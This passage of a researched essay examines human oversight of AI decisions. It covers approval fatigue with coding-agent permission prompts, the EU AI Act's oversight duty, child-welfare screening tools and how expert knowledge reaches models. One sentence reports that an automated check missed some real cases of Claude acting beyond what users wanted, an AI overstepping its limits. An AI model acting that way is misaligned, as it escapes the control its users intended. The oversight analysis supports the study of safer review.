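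Gaube and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that human overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. In the grading experiment, for example, an undermarked pupil fared worse when the teacher believed an AI had done the marking, even though the teacher had the same evidence in both cases.

### Approving what AI agents do

Programmers who work with AI agents now routinely approve the agents' actions. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's agents make good oversight especially difficult. The user has to supervise the agent while trying to finish a task. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and a command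 that looks harmless may be dangerous given what the agent did ten steps earlier. After enough requests, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people miss errors, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what.

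Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% did so early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught six that the automated check had missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Campagner and colleagues' point about overlapping mistakes applies here, because the automated check also blocked nearly all the dangerous commands that people caught.

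Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which might explain why they caught so little overall, but less obviously explains the drop during a session. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

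Programmers' own accounts are slightly more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. Most also said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

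People seem to engage more when reviewing a whole plan than a single action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap doesn't prove that users review plans better, because a plan is also more likely to differ from what they had in mind. But users can usually judge whether a plan is what they want done, whereas judging a single command requires them to foresee its technical consequences.

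Wrongly stopping an agent's safe command usually wastes only a few seconds or minutes, while letting a dangerous one through may delete a company's database. Review can therefore break even despite many wrongful stops, and even a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands may prevent more harm than they cause. The larger burden is the attention people give to hundreds of safe requests, and reviewing so many also makes them worse at spotting the dangerous one.

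People who write rules for an agent in advance may still have to make many decisions case by case. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written by the participants blocked less overreach than either case-by-case approval or automated review, partly because participants set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decisions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

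*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes during a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that agents that prove reliable need fewer approvals. Choosing by risk is sounder than relaxing approvals for reliable agents. A long record of safe routine commands is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a command that could wipe a server, because it may never have faced that choice.

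Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans in August 2026. In this mode, software reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user, and Claude Code falls back to manual approval only after the software blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This spares users most of the approval requests that wore them out, but they never see a dangerous command that the software wrongly clears.

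### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer summarises the article, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
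- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign human oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to do it.

The duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that systems already on the market by then generally come under the Act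 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic could therefore buy an X-ray program in 2027 and use it for years without the duty ever applying.

The participants in the heart-sound experiment had much of what Article 14 requires. They knew the AI's reported accuracy and its rate of false alarms, and they could overrule every suggestion. But the accuracy figure had gone out of date, and they had no reliable way to find that out. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can see only procedures, such as whether a hospital appointed and trained someone, and not the capability the law requires. The European Commission's draft guidelines do address the most obvious evasion. Under them, adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

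In 2022 Ben Green made a more fundamental criticism, arguing that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that rules for government algorithms require. The rules therefore leave a flawed algorithm unfixed while making it look safe enough for an agency to adopt. When it fails, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch the error rather than on those who chose the system. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Green would require the agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in practice.

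The experiments support Green's premise that people often fail at oversight. They do not test the political claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Weak review can also be better than none, as it may have been in Michigan's benefit fraud system. Green's remedy still makes sense, because an agency that relies on reviewers should know how many errors they catch.

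### Ways to improve review

The usual proposal is to train people to catch these errors. Experience of the task probably helps, since the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, though they still read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. General warnings look less promising. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, says in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a training programme based on this idea.

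Reviewers also need time. The US health research agency AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation particularly when they are rushed or overloaded, and that AI tools are often meant to relieve those same people. A hospital that wants a full check has to give up some of the time the AI saves. Abboud's reports take about 30 seconds less with AI drafts, but much of that saving would be lost if radiologists had to read each image thoroughly before opening the draft. Time alone is not enough, since the heart-sound participants set their own pace and still deferred to the AI.

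Reviewers need the authority to refuse, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for slowing things down will approve what the machine proposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations drop productivity targets for reviewers and keep the job away from anyone who benefits from an approval. Programmers who check their own agents do benefit, since each approval brings their task closer to completion. More authority also makes it easier for reviewers to replace right answers with wrong ones, as the bail judges' overrides showed.

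Another common suggestion is that the machine should explain its proposals better. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider this useful but insufficient, because people seldom study explanations in detail, and an explanation can be wrong or act as one more anchor on the reviewer's judgement. The three prefer measures that make reviewers think, such as asking what evidence would change their mind, but acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

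They also recommend having people record their own view before they see the machine's, although this did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. It might still help with other tasks or with specially trained reviewers, but a hospital should test it before relying on it.

A more direct check is to plant errors. The hospital inserts reports that it knows to be wrong, sees whether the reviewer catches them and removes any the reviewer misses before they reach a patient. Someone who misses several may need a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors also help to interpret the override rate. If a reviewer overrides the machine less often than last year, that rate alone cannot show whether the machine has improved or the reviewer has stopped checking its work.

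As with referral, a useful measurement needs many cases. With 50 planted errors and a reviewer who catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Whether the reviewer helps overall also depends on how often they spoil right answers, which planted errors don't measure. To find that rate, the hospital has to compare overrides with independent evidence, such as later scans. Even with 1,000 right answers, it could not reliably distinguish a reviewer who spoils 4% of them from one who spoils 3.2%, the break-even rate.

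Reviewers may reasonably object to being monitored in this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to rate staff, and that people start to work towards any measure once they are judged by it. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also learn to tell them from real ones.

Much of the monitoring could focus on the machine instead. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice a malfunction, because they can see many cases at once. Recording the doctor's answer before showing the AI's would help them do this, even if it doesn't help the doctor. Suppose doctors working alone are right about 75% of the heart sounds, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with the AI on 30% of cases when it is 90% accurate,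 45% when it is 60% accurate, and 75% when it is always wrong. A hospital that tracked the disagreement rate could detect a change without knowing the right answers, but it would still have to find out whether the AI, the doctors or the patients were responsible.

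## Why some decisions cannot be handed over one case at a time

Suppose a hospital had a perfect referral rule, and reviewers who never got tired and never deferred to the machine. The fallback design would then suit chest X-rays well, but it could still fail for decisions that need complex judgement. The design cuts the work into separate cases and passes some of them to a person, which makes sense only if:

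- each case arrives whole, with the facts that matter already in the record;
- somebody has already framed the question;
- the question has an answer that somebody can check later;
- cases are independent, so that deciding one does not change another;
- whoever decides a case need not have done the inquiry behind it.

Reading a chest X-ray, unlike child-welfare screening, comes close to meeting all five conditions. For instance, one patient's X-ray has no bearing on another's, and the radiologist need not have taken the image.

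### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for people who think a child may be at risk. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator to the family's home, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, screeners have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records, such as court, jail and earlier child-welfare records, to score from 1 to 20 how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years.

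A score above 17 normally makes an investigation the default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to drop the case (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The fallback design therefore applies mainly to the highest scores. In most other cases, a person sees the score and makes the decision.

Soon after the launch, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros where the county had records, so the tool displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked whether call workers had noticed the errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers referred almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators, who do not see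 the score, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The lower rate for mistaken flags suggests that workers noticed some of the errors, but they still went along with most of them. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also found a slight automation bias in flagged cases.

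De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Their study is good evidence for giving people discretion and access to the raw information. It is weaker evidence that people know better than a tool that is working properly, because it judged workers' decisions against the score the tool should have shown. A stricter fallback design, in which the tool dropped low-scoring cases by itself, would also have lost much of the benefit, because nobody would have looked at the families whose records had come back as zeros.

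Discretion also narrowed a racial gap in investigations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. That policy would have covered 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the tool, because the hypothetical policy investigates more children overall. But even if the county had investigated only the 26% of children with a mandatory flag, the gap would have been 11.7 points. Part of the reason may be the weight workers gave old records. One worker in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic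 Decisions* (2022) dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to what was happening now.

Workers' own decisions showed a racial gap before the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the tool, found that it cut this gap from 10.9 points by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among the highest scores, where investigation had become the default. An earlier study by Fogliato and colleagues, which covered a shorter period, found no significant change. If the later result is right, the workers and the tool together treated Black and white families more equally than either would have alone, partly because a rule limited the workers' discretion.

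### Assembling the case and choosing the question

Hotline screeners put each case together before they run the tool, which includes deciding who belongs in it. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that screeners first check the information with the person who called, compare it with official data and add other relevant members of the household.

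Whom a screener includes in a case can determine its score. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. One screener described a mother with no history of child-welfare involvement. When the screener added the father, who had children with other women known to the agency, the case became an automatic investigation. In another case, a high score seemed to come mainly from a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In a third, the score was low because the tool had no information about the visiting relative who had prompted the call.

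Better records would help with facts that somebody has already written down or said aloud. The county started feeding the type of allegation into the tool in 2018, and a current language model could read a full transcript of the call. But somebody still has to think to ask whether the father lives at home, and agents have often failed at tasks that require noticing what is missing. If a machine learned to ask good questions, the county would have automated part of the inquiry, a much larger job than scoring a finished record.

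Someone also has to decide which question to ask. The tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years, but the screeners mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers reported only for missing school. Their family history could produce a high score, even though missing school did not put a 15-year-old in danger.

A county may reasonably choose to consider long-term risk, since an agency that looks only at immediate danger may miss years of neglect. The tool's designers meant it to complement the screeners' focus on immediate danger, but Kawakami and colleagues found that nobody had made clear to workers how to combine the two time frames. The framing problem would shrink if managers settled on a single aim, as the law does for bail.

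A third question is whether an investigation would do any good. Suppose two children each have a 20% chance of serious harm, and a visit would halve the risk for one and make no difference to the other. A score that predicts harm ranks them equally, but only one visit is worth making. A tool could try to predict the benefit of a visit instead, but it would need evidence about what happens to similar families with and without one.

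### Checking the answer

A radiologist's mistake may show up on a later scan, but a child welfare tool's mistakes are harder to detect because the outcome it predicts, a child's removal from home, is itself a decision by the authorities. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that an investigation was bound to raise the risk of removal, because only the agency could remove a child. A removal may therefore confirm that the family was dangerous, or show only that the agency was watching it.

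Whether a tool or the people using it appear more accurate can also depend on the data and on which cases are excluded. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the score alone was more accurate (51.0%) than workers using it (46.5%). After the county sent corrected data and recommended different rules for excluding cases, the workers were more accurate (50.4%) than the score alone (48.4%). The researchers concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

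The same observation can support opposite conclusions. A therapist in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of a different child-welfare tool, explained that children's behaviour can get worse when they start therapy because they are working through something painful. On the assessment form, these children look the same as children whose condition is deteriorating.

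Despite these problems, a county can evaluate a tool using outcomes that its own staff do not control. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records to do this. They ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county, covering 4,681 children. Teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some families and not for others. Both groups had the same overall rate of investigation, but children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

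That is strong evidence that the tool improved decisions on average, but it does not show which decisions were right. A child who stayed out of hospital may have been safe all along, may have been saved by a visit, or may have suffered neglect that never led to an admission. The county can compare two ways of working over thousands of families, but learning to defer needs the correct answer for each case, which the county cannot provide.

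### When one decision affects the next

Investigators have limited time, so a decision to visit one family affects how soon they can reach another. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. One screener thought that following the tool in every case would require at least 50% more caseworkers. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor drop a case with a score of 13, partly to avoid adding to the caseworkers' load.

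Engineers can handle this kind of dependence well by setting a quota or by raising the threshold for referral when the queue is long. Both methods assume that the cases don't change while they wait.

At the hotline, earlier reports raise the score of later ones. Screeners described parents in custody disputes who reported each other again and again, and such a feud can eventually trigger an investigation whatever the latest allegation is. A programmer could count all the reports from one feud as a single report, but somebody would first have to identify the feud, because repeated reports can also mean that several people have independently noticed a child in trouble.

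### Deciding without having done the inquiry

In a fallback design, the person usually sees a case only after the machine has gathered the evidence and reduced it to a score or a proposal. But the person who investigates a case often knows more than they write down. For example, screeners considered who was calling, what the caller might want, and whether a cultural misunderstanding had led to the report. Little of this can be recorded in a menu of allegation types.

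Organisations nevertheless often separate inquiry from decision. Judges rely on probation officers' reports, and the Allegheny supervisors decide cases without having taken the calls. They can do this partly because they can reopen the inquiry. A supervisor can send a report back for more information, and supervisors and screeners, who shared an office, often discussed cases in which the score did not fit the allegation. People can therefore decide on the basis of somebody else's inquiry if they have time to question it and somebody to ask, but a reviewer given only a score and a choice of two buttons has neither.

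Some decisions in the 2026 US war on Iran were yes-or-no choices at the end of a very fast targeting process. On 28 February, the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and ranks targets, and it struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials said a Pentagon inquiry had blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI. They said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data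 and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which the United States denies. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the intelligence. If the reports about the database are right, an officer who consulted only its record of the site would have found a military target, however carefully they read it.

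### Who takes the blame

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed humans, not AI, for the strike, pointing to stale data that people had entered into the system. That may be true, but it doesn't settle which people were responsible. Candidates include those who kept the databases separate, those who set the pace of the attack and those who approved the target.

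The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the last person involved in a decision is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to make sense of confusing readings.

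A milder version of the problem can arise without a disaster. Allegheny supervisors were formally allowed to drop a high-scoring case, but they had to justify it in writing each time. They also knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they did so. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, and some admitted approving investigations against their own judgement. When caseworkers complained about pointless visits, the supervisors struggled to explain these decisions, partly because caseworkers do not see the score. The supervisors had to answer for decisions that the default and the monitoring had partly determined.

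People can also use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse too much. Some operators are careless, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions. Removing all blame from the last person might therefore make automation bias worse. A better approach is to match responsibility to what each person controls. A supervisor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a clear warning in the caller's account. Managers should be responsible for the default, the workload and the pressure not to override, since only they can change them.

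### Alternatives and their costs

For tasks like these, an agency can let a person lead the inquiry while the machine supplies evidence, which Natarajan and colleagues call AI-in-the-loop. They argue that such a system should be tested by taking the AI away and seeing what happens to people's decisions. Grimon and Mills ran a trial of this kind. Teams of about five workers discussed each family and could consult the score, but were free to ignore it. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

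The teams' notes suggest that, with the score available, they talked more about family structure and about what had changed at home. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The benefits came mostly in the more complex cases. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers some of the effort of digging through a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. They also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the score alone would have done, but this is less certain than the fall in injuries because legal and practical obstacles prevented the researchers from testing the score by itself.

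The machine need not give a score. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied intensive care doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Earlier AI systems recommended a treatment, but hospitals had not adopted them despite promising results on paper. The researchers built displays from eight kinds of evidence, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and the predicted risk under a plan the doctor selects. They asked 25 physicians to think aloud while working through difficult cases.

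Some evidence prompted doctors to consider alternatives, and some helped them resolve contradictions in the record. Doctors found evidence most useful when it was relevant to the decision they were making and told them something they did not already know. The study followed doctors' reasoning, not patients' survival, so it cannot show that the displays improve treatment. This design also does not remove the machine's influence, because choosing which evidence to display frames the question to some extent.

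The main drawback of letting people lead is the time it takes. US child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, and having a team discuss each one saves far less work than automatic screening would. People also make different decisions from one another. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between individual screeners after the tool and its defaults were introduced. An agency might lose this improvement if it made the score purely advisory.

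A cheaper option is to let the machine decide and have people review cases only on appeal. Unlike a referral by the machine, an appeal lets the person affected supply missing facts and argue that the agency asked the wrong question. But many people never appeal. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects 1,000 people and one in ten appeals. Even if the reviewers correct every mistake they see, 900 people still go without benefits. Those who don't appeal may well be ill, frightened or unable to understand the rejection letter.

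Appeals also tend to catch only one kind of error. People who are refused a benefit have a reason to complain, but people who receive one by mistake do not. In child welfare, the more dangerous error is failing to investigate when a child is being neglected, and there may be nobody who can appeal it. The child cannot, and Grimon and Mills note that when the county they studied decided not to investigate, the family often never learned that anyone had reported it.

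A one-way rule lets the machine act alone only when making the less harmful decision. Nowak (2026) proposes such a rule for humanitarian aid in *AllotNet*, a model that ranks households in need. The system may put people in a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone. Nowak bases the case for caution on the record of existing schemes. In Togo, a programme that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. Other methods also miss many people. In a review of 42 schemes in 25 countries, every scheme missed at least 44%.

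The rule is easy to understand and audit, but nobody has shown that it works for this system, which Nowak has so far trained only on an artificial population. It also offers less protection when money is short. Humanitarian appeals in 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. If the budget runs out a quarter of the way down the queue, everyone below that point gets nothing, which is in effect an automated rejection that nobody had to sign. Reviewers would need to check a sample from the bottom of the queue as well as the top, and the agency would need to tell people their place in it.

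One-way rules also require agreement about which error is worse. Allegheny County's one-way rule for high scores requires a supervisor to approve a decision to drop a case but not a decision to investigate it. That makes sense if missing an endangered child is worse than an unnecessary investigation, but a family investigated several times because of somebody else's feud might disagree. There is less dispute about X-rays, but if a program could only flag images and never clear them, radiologists would still have to read every image.

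## What machines learn from the people in the loop

The fourth premise of the corrective argument is that the machine learns from people's decisions, but this does not happen automatically. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) studied radiology software in the United States when regulators approved a frozen version of each program and required a new approval for any improvement. If a hospital stores corrections and retrains the program, the result depends on the form of the corrections and on which cases people see.

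### How much an answer can carry

Information theory measures answers in bits. An answer chosen from *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, and less if the answer is predictable. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, so each decision carries about 0.19 bits on average. A ranking of five items has 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so it carries up to 6.9 bits.

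In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether richer questions help a program learn faster. The program learned to tell words with positive connotations, such as "healthy", from words with negative ones, such as "scary". Its three types of question required a person to label one word, to pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it, or to rank four words and place a line between the positive and negative ones. The line works like a fifth item, so the ranking has 120 possible answers.

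| Question | Maximum information | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Time per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 1,310 | 4.4 seconds | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 bits | 468 | 6.5 seconds | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and draw the line | 6.9 bits | 191 | 17.3 seconds | 55 minutes |

Ranking four words cut the number of answers by 85%, but it cut the total time by only about 42% because each answer took four times as long. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that ranking ten words gave the most information per second and cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. The timings came from real people, but the researchers simulated the answers from existing ratings, so the answers do not reflect fatigue. The best question also depends on the task, and it became a choice between two words when the researchers assumed different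 response times.

All these figures include the benefit of active learning, in which the program chooses what to ask about. With randomly chosen words, simple labelling needed more than 2,000 answers to reach the same accuracy. To choose a word, the program generates many versions of itself that fit the answers so far, and compares their predictions:

*expected information = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions*

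Suppose half the versions of a model give a word a 95% chance of being positive and the other half give it a 5% chance. The average prediction is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but each version has only 0.29 bits of its own. A person's label should therefore provide about 0.71 bits of information. For a neutral word such as "table", every version might predict 50%. The expected information is then zero, because people disagree about the word and one more label would not resolve the disagreement.

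Referral queues and active learning both tend to send people the cases where the machine's prediction is uncertain. But referral is meant for cases that a person will decide better today, while active learning is meant to collect answers that will improve later decisions. A radiologist may be the right person to read an unusually blurred X-ray even if training on the label would barely improve the program.

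### What gets lost on the way

People can pass on what they know in at least six ways, and each leaves something out.

| Channel | What reaches the model | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The answer to a fixed question | Doubts, reasons and anything the question left out |
| Override | The answer that replaced the machine's | Why the person changed it |
| Demonstration | The steps a person took | The aim, and the options the person rejected |
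| Comparison | Which of several items is better | How much better it is, and whether any of them is good enough |
| Written reason | Facts and arguments | Skills the person cannot explain |
| Scoring rubric | Criteria that apply to many cases | Qualities that no criterion covers |

A radiologist who hesitates between "normal" and "early pneumonia" before choosing "normal" produces the same label as one who had no doubt. Asking people to compare images avoids some of this difficulty, because they can often say which of two images looks worse without agreeing on where "abnormal" begins. But someone still has to set that threshold before the program can make decisions.

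Demonstrations give the machine much more detail, but it has to infer what the person was trying to do. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes AI agents that learn from professionals, acknowledges that many different accounts of an expert's method will fit any limited set of observations. If a radiologist opens last year's X-ray, a recording cannot show whether they always do this or had noticed something odd. Asking the radiologist would help if they know why they did it.

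### Knowing more than one can tell

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their explanations into if-then rules. This was slow, and the rules often left out much of what made the specialists good. Engineers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had suggested a reason for it in the 1960s, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. The neonatal nurses in Klein's research had this kind of knowledge.

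Early rule-based systems in radiology largely failed, according to Lebovitz and colleagues. Simpler medical warnings still use rules, and physicians override them about half the time, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine. With machine learning, developers can avoid interviewing experts about their reasoning, because the system needs the experts' answers rather than explanations of them.

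*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares two guides to responding when a child makes a maths mistake. The first came from earlier research, in which expert tutors explained their approach in interviews and the researchers turned their explanations into three steps. For the second, Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o conversations in which novices and experts had responded to the same mistakes, and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then tested both guides on GPT-4o and on people who had never tutored maths. In both tests, the guide based on the experts' behaviour led to better replies. It mainly added details of how experts talk to pupils.

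GPT-4o also scored the replies, although the researchers compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors. They did not measure whether children learned more. Still, the experiment suggests that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, since a model wrote it down in a form that novices could use.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of human judgement written criteria leave out. They collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or a software project accepted a piece of code. One set of models predicted these judgements from checks that a computer can run, such as whether the code passes its tests. A second set also used a language model's scores on written criteria. A third learned from the texts themselves. If the third set predicts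 better than the second, people must be responding to something the checks and criteria miss.

Checks and written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the shared preferences in code, maths, journalism and law, but for only 61% to 85% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. Because they might have overlooked some criteria, the researchers ran several automated searches and used the rate of new discoveries to estimate how much was still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by counting how many fish in a second catch already carry a tag from the first. Spangher and colleagues claim only that the other explanations they tested do not account for the remaining gap, not that the gap is tacit knowledge. The judgements also measure approval rather than correctness.

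### Rubrics

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used written criteria to train language models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each question comes with a checklist, or rubric, of what a good answer should contain. A language model scores answers against the rubric, and the training rewards higher scores. Developers can therefore train a model on tasks that have no single answer for a computer to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes experts' rubrics for following complex instructions. Training with these rubrics also helped models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on unfamiliar agent tasks. In maths, rubrics can penalise a faulty step even when the final answer is correct, which a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

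A rubric uses an expert's time well, because one criterion can apply to thousands of answers. Experts can find it hard to say what they look for, which was also a problem when building expert systems in the 1980s. But a language model can apply a loose criterion, such as "explains the risk in plain words", whereas an expert system needed an exact rule.

Training on a rubric can also make a model worse at what the rubric leaves out. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a model gave to written criteria, the more it lost of the preferences that nobody had written down, but the reverse did not happen. A rubric for X-ray reports could reasonably require a mention of every visible fracture, but a program trained only to satisfy it might become worse at whatever else makes a report useful. Examples and rubrics let people convey considerably more to machines, and they work best together.

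### How medical "ground truth" is made

Developers call the labels they train and test on "ground truth". Over 11 months in 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues followed 23 managers at a large US hospital, most of them practising radiologists, as they considered five AI tools and learned how the tools' labels had been produced. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and carried out 22 interviews.

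All five tools had high reported accuracy but disappointed in the hospital's own trials. A program for outlining brain tumours included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. When the managers looked for an explanation, they began to question the labels. The radiologists who labelled images for a mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with a program that was not given them either. In ordinary clinical work, radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore earlier images.

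The hospital's own labels were not much better. Radiologists had several accepted ways to mark the edge of a tumour, and they disagreed about how old a child's bones looked. In a program that moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, the label for an enlarged heart reflected a decision about which patients to prioritise as well as a medical finding. The managers changed it from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the program treated as urgent.

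Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish an expert's "know-what", such as a diagnosis, from the "know-how" the expert uses to make an uncertain diagnosis good enough to act on. A radiologist's know-how may include comparing old images, ordering another scan or phoning a colleague. Labels record the diagnosis but none of this work. The hospital they studied still decided to go further with three of the AI tools it was considering, partly because its existing methods for measuring tumours and bone age were so poor.

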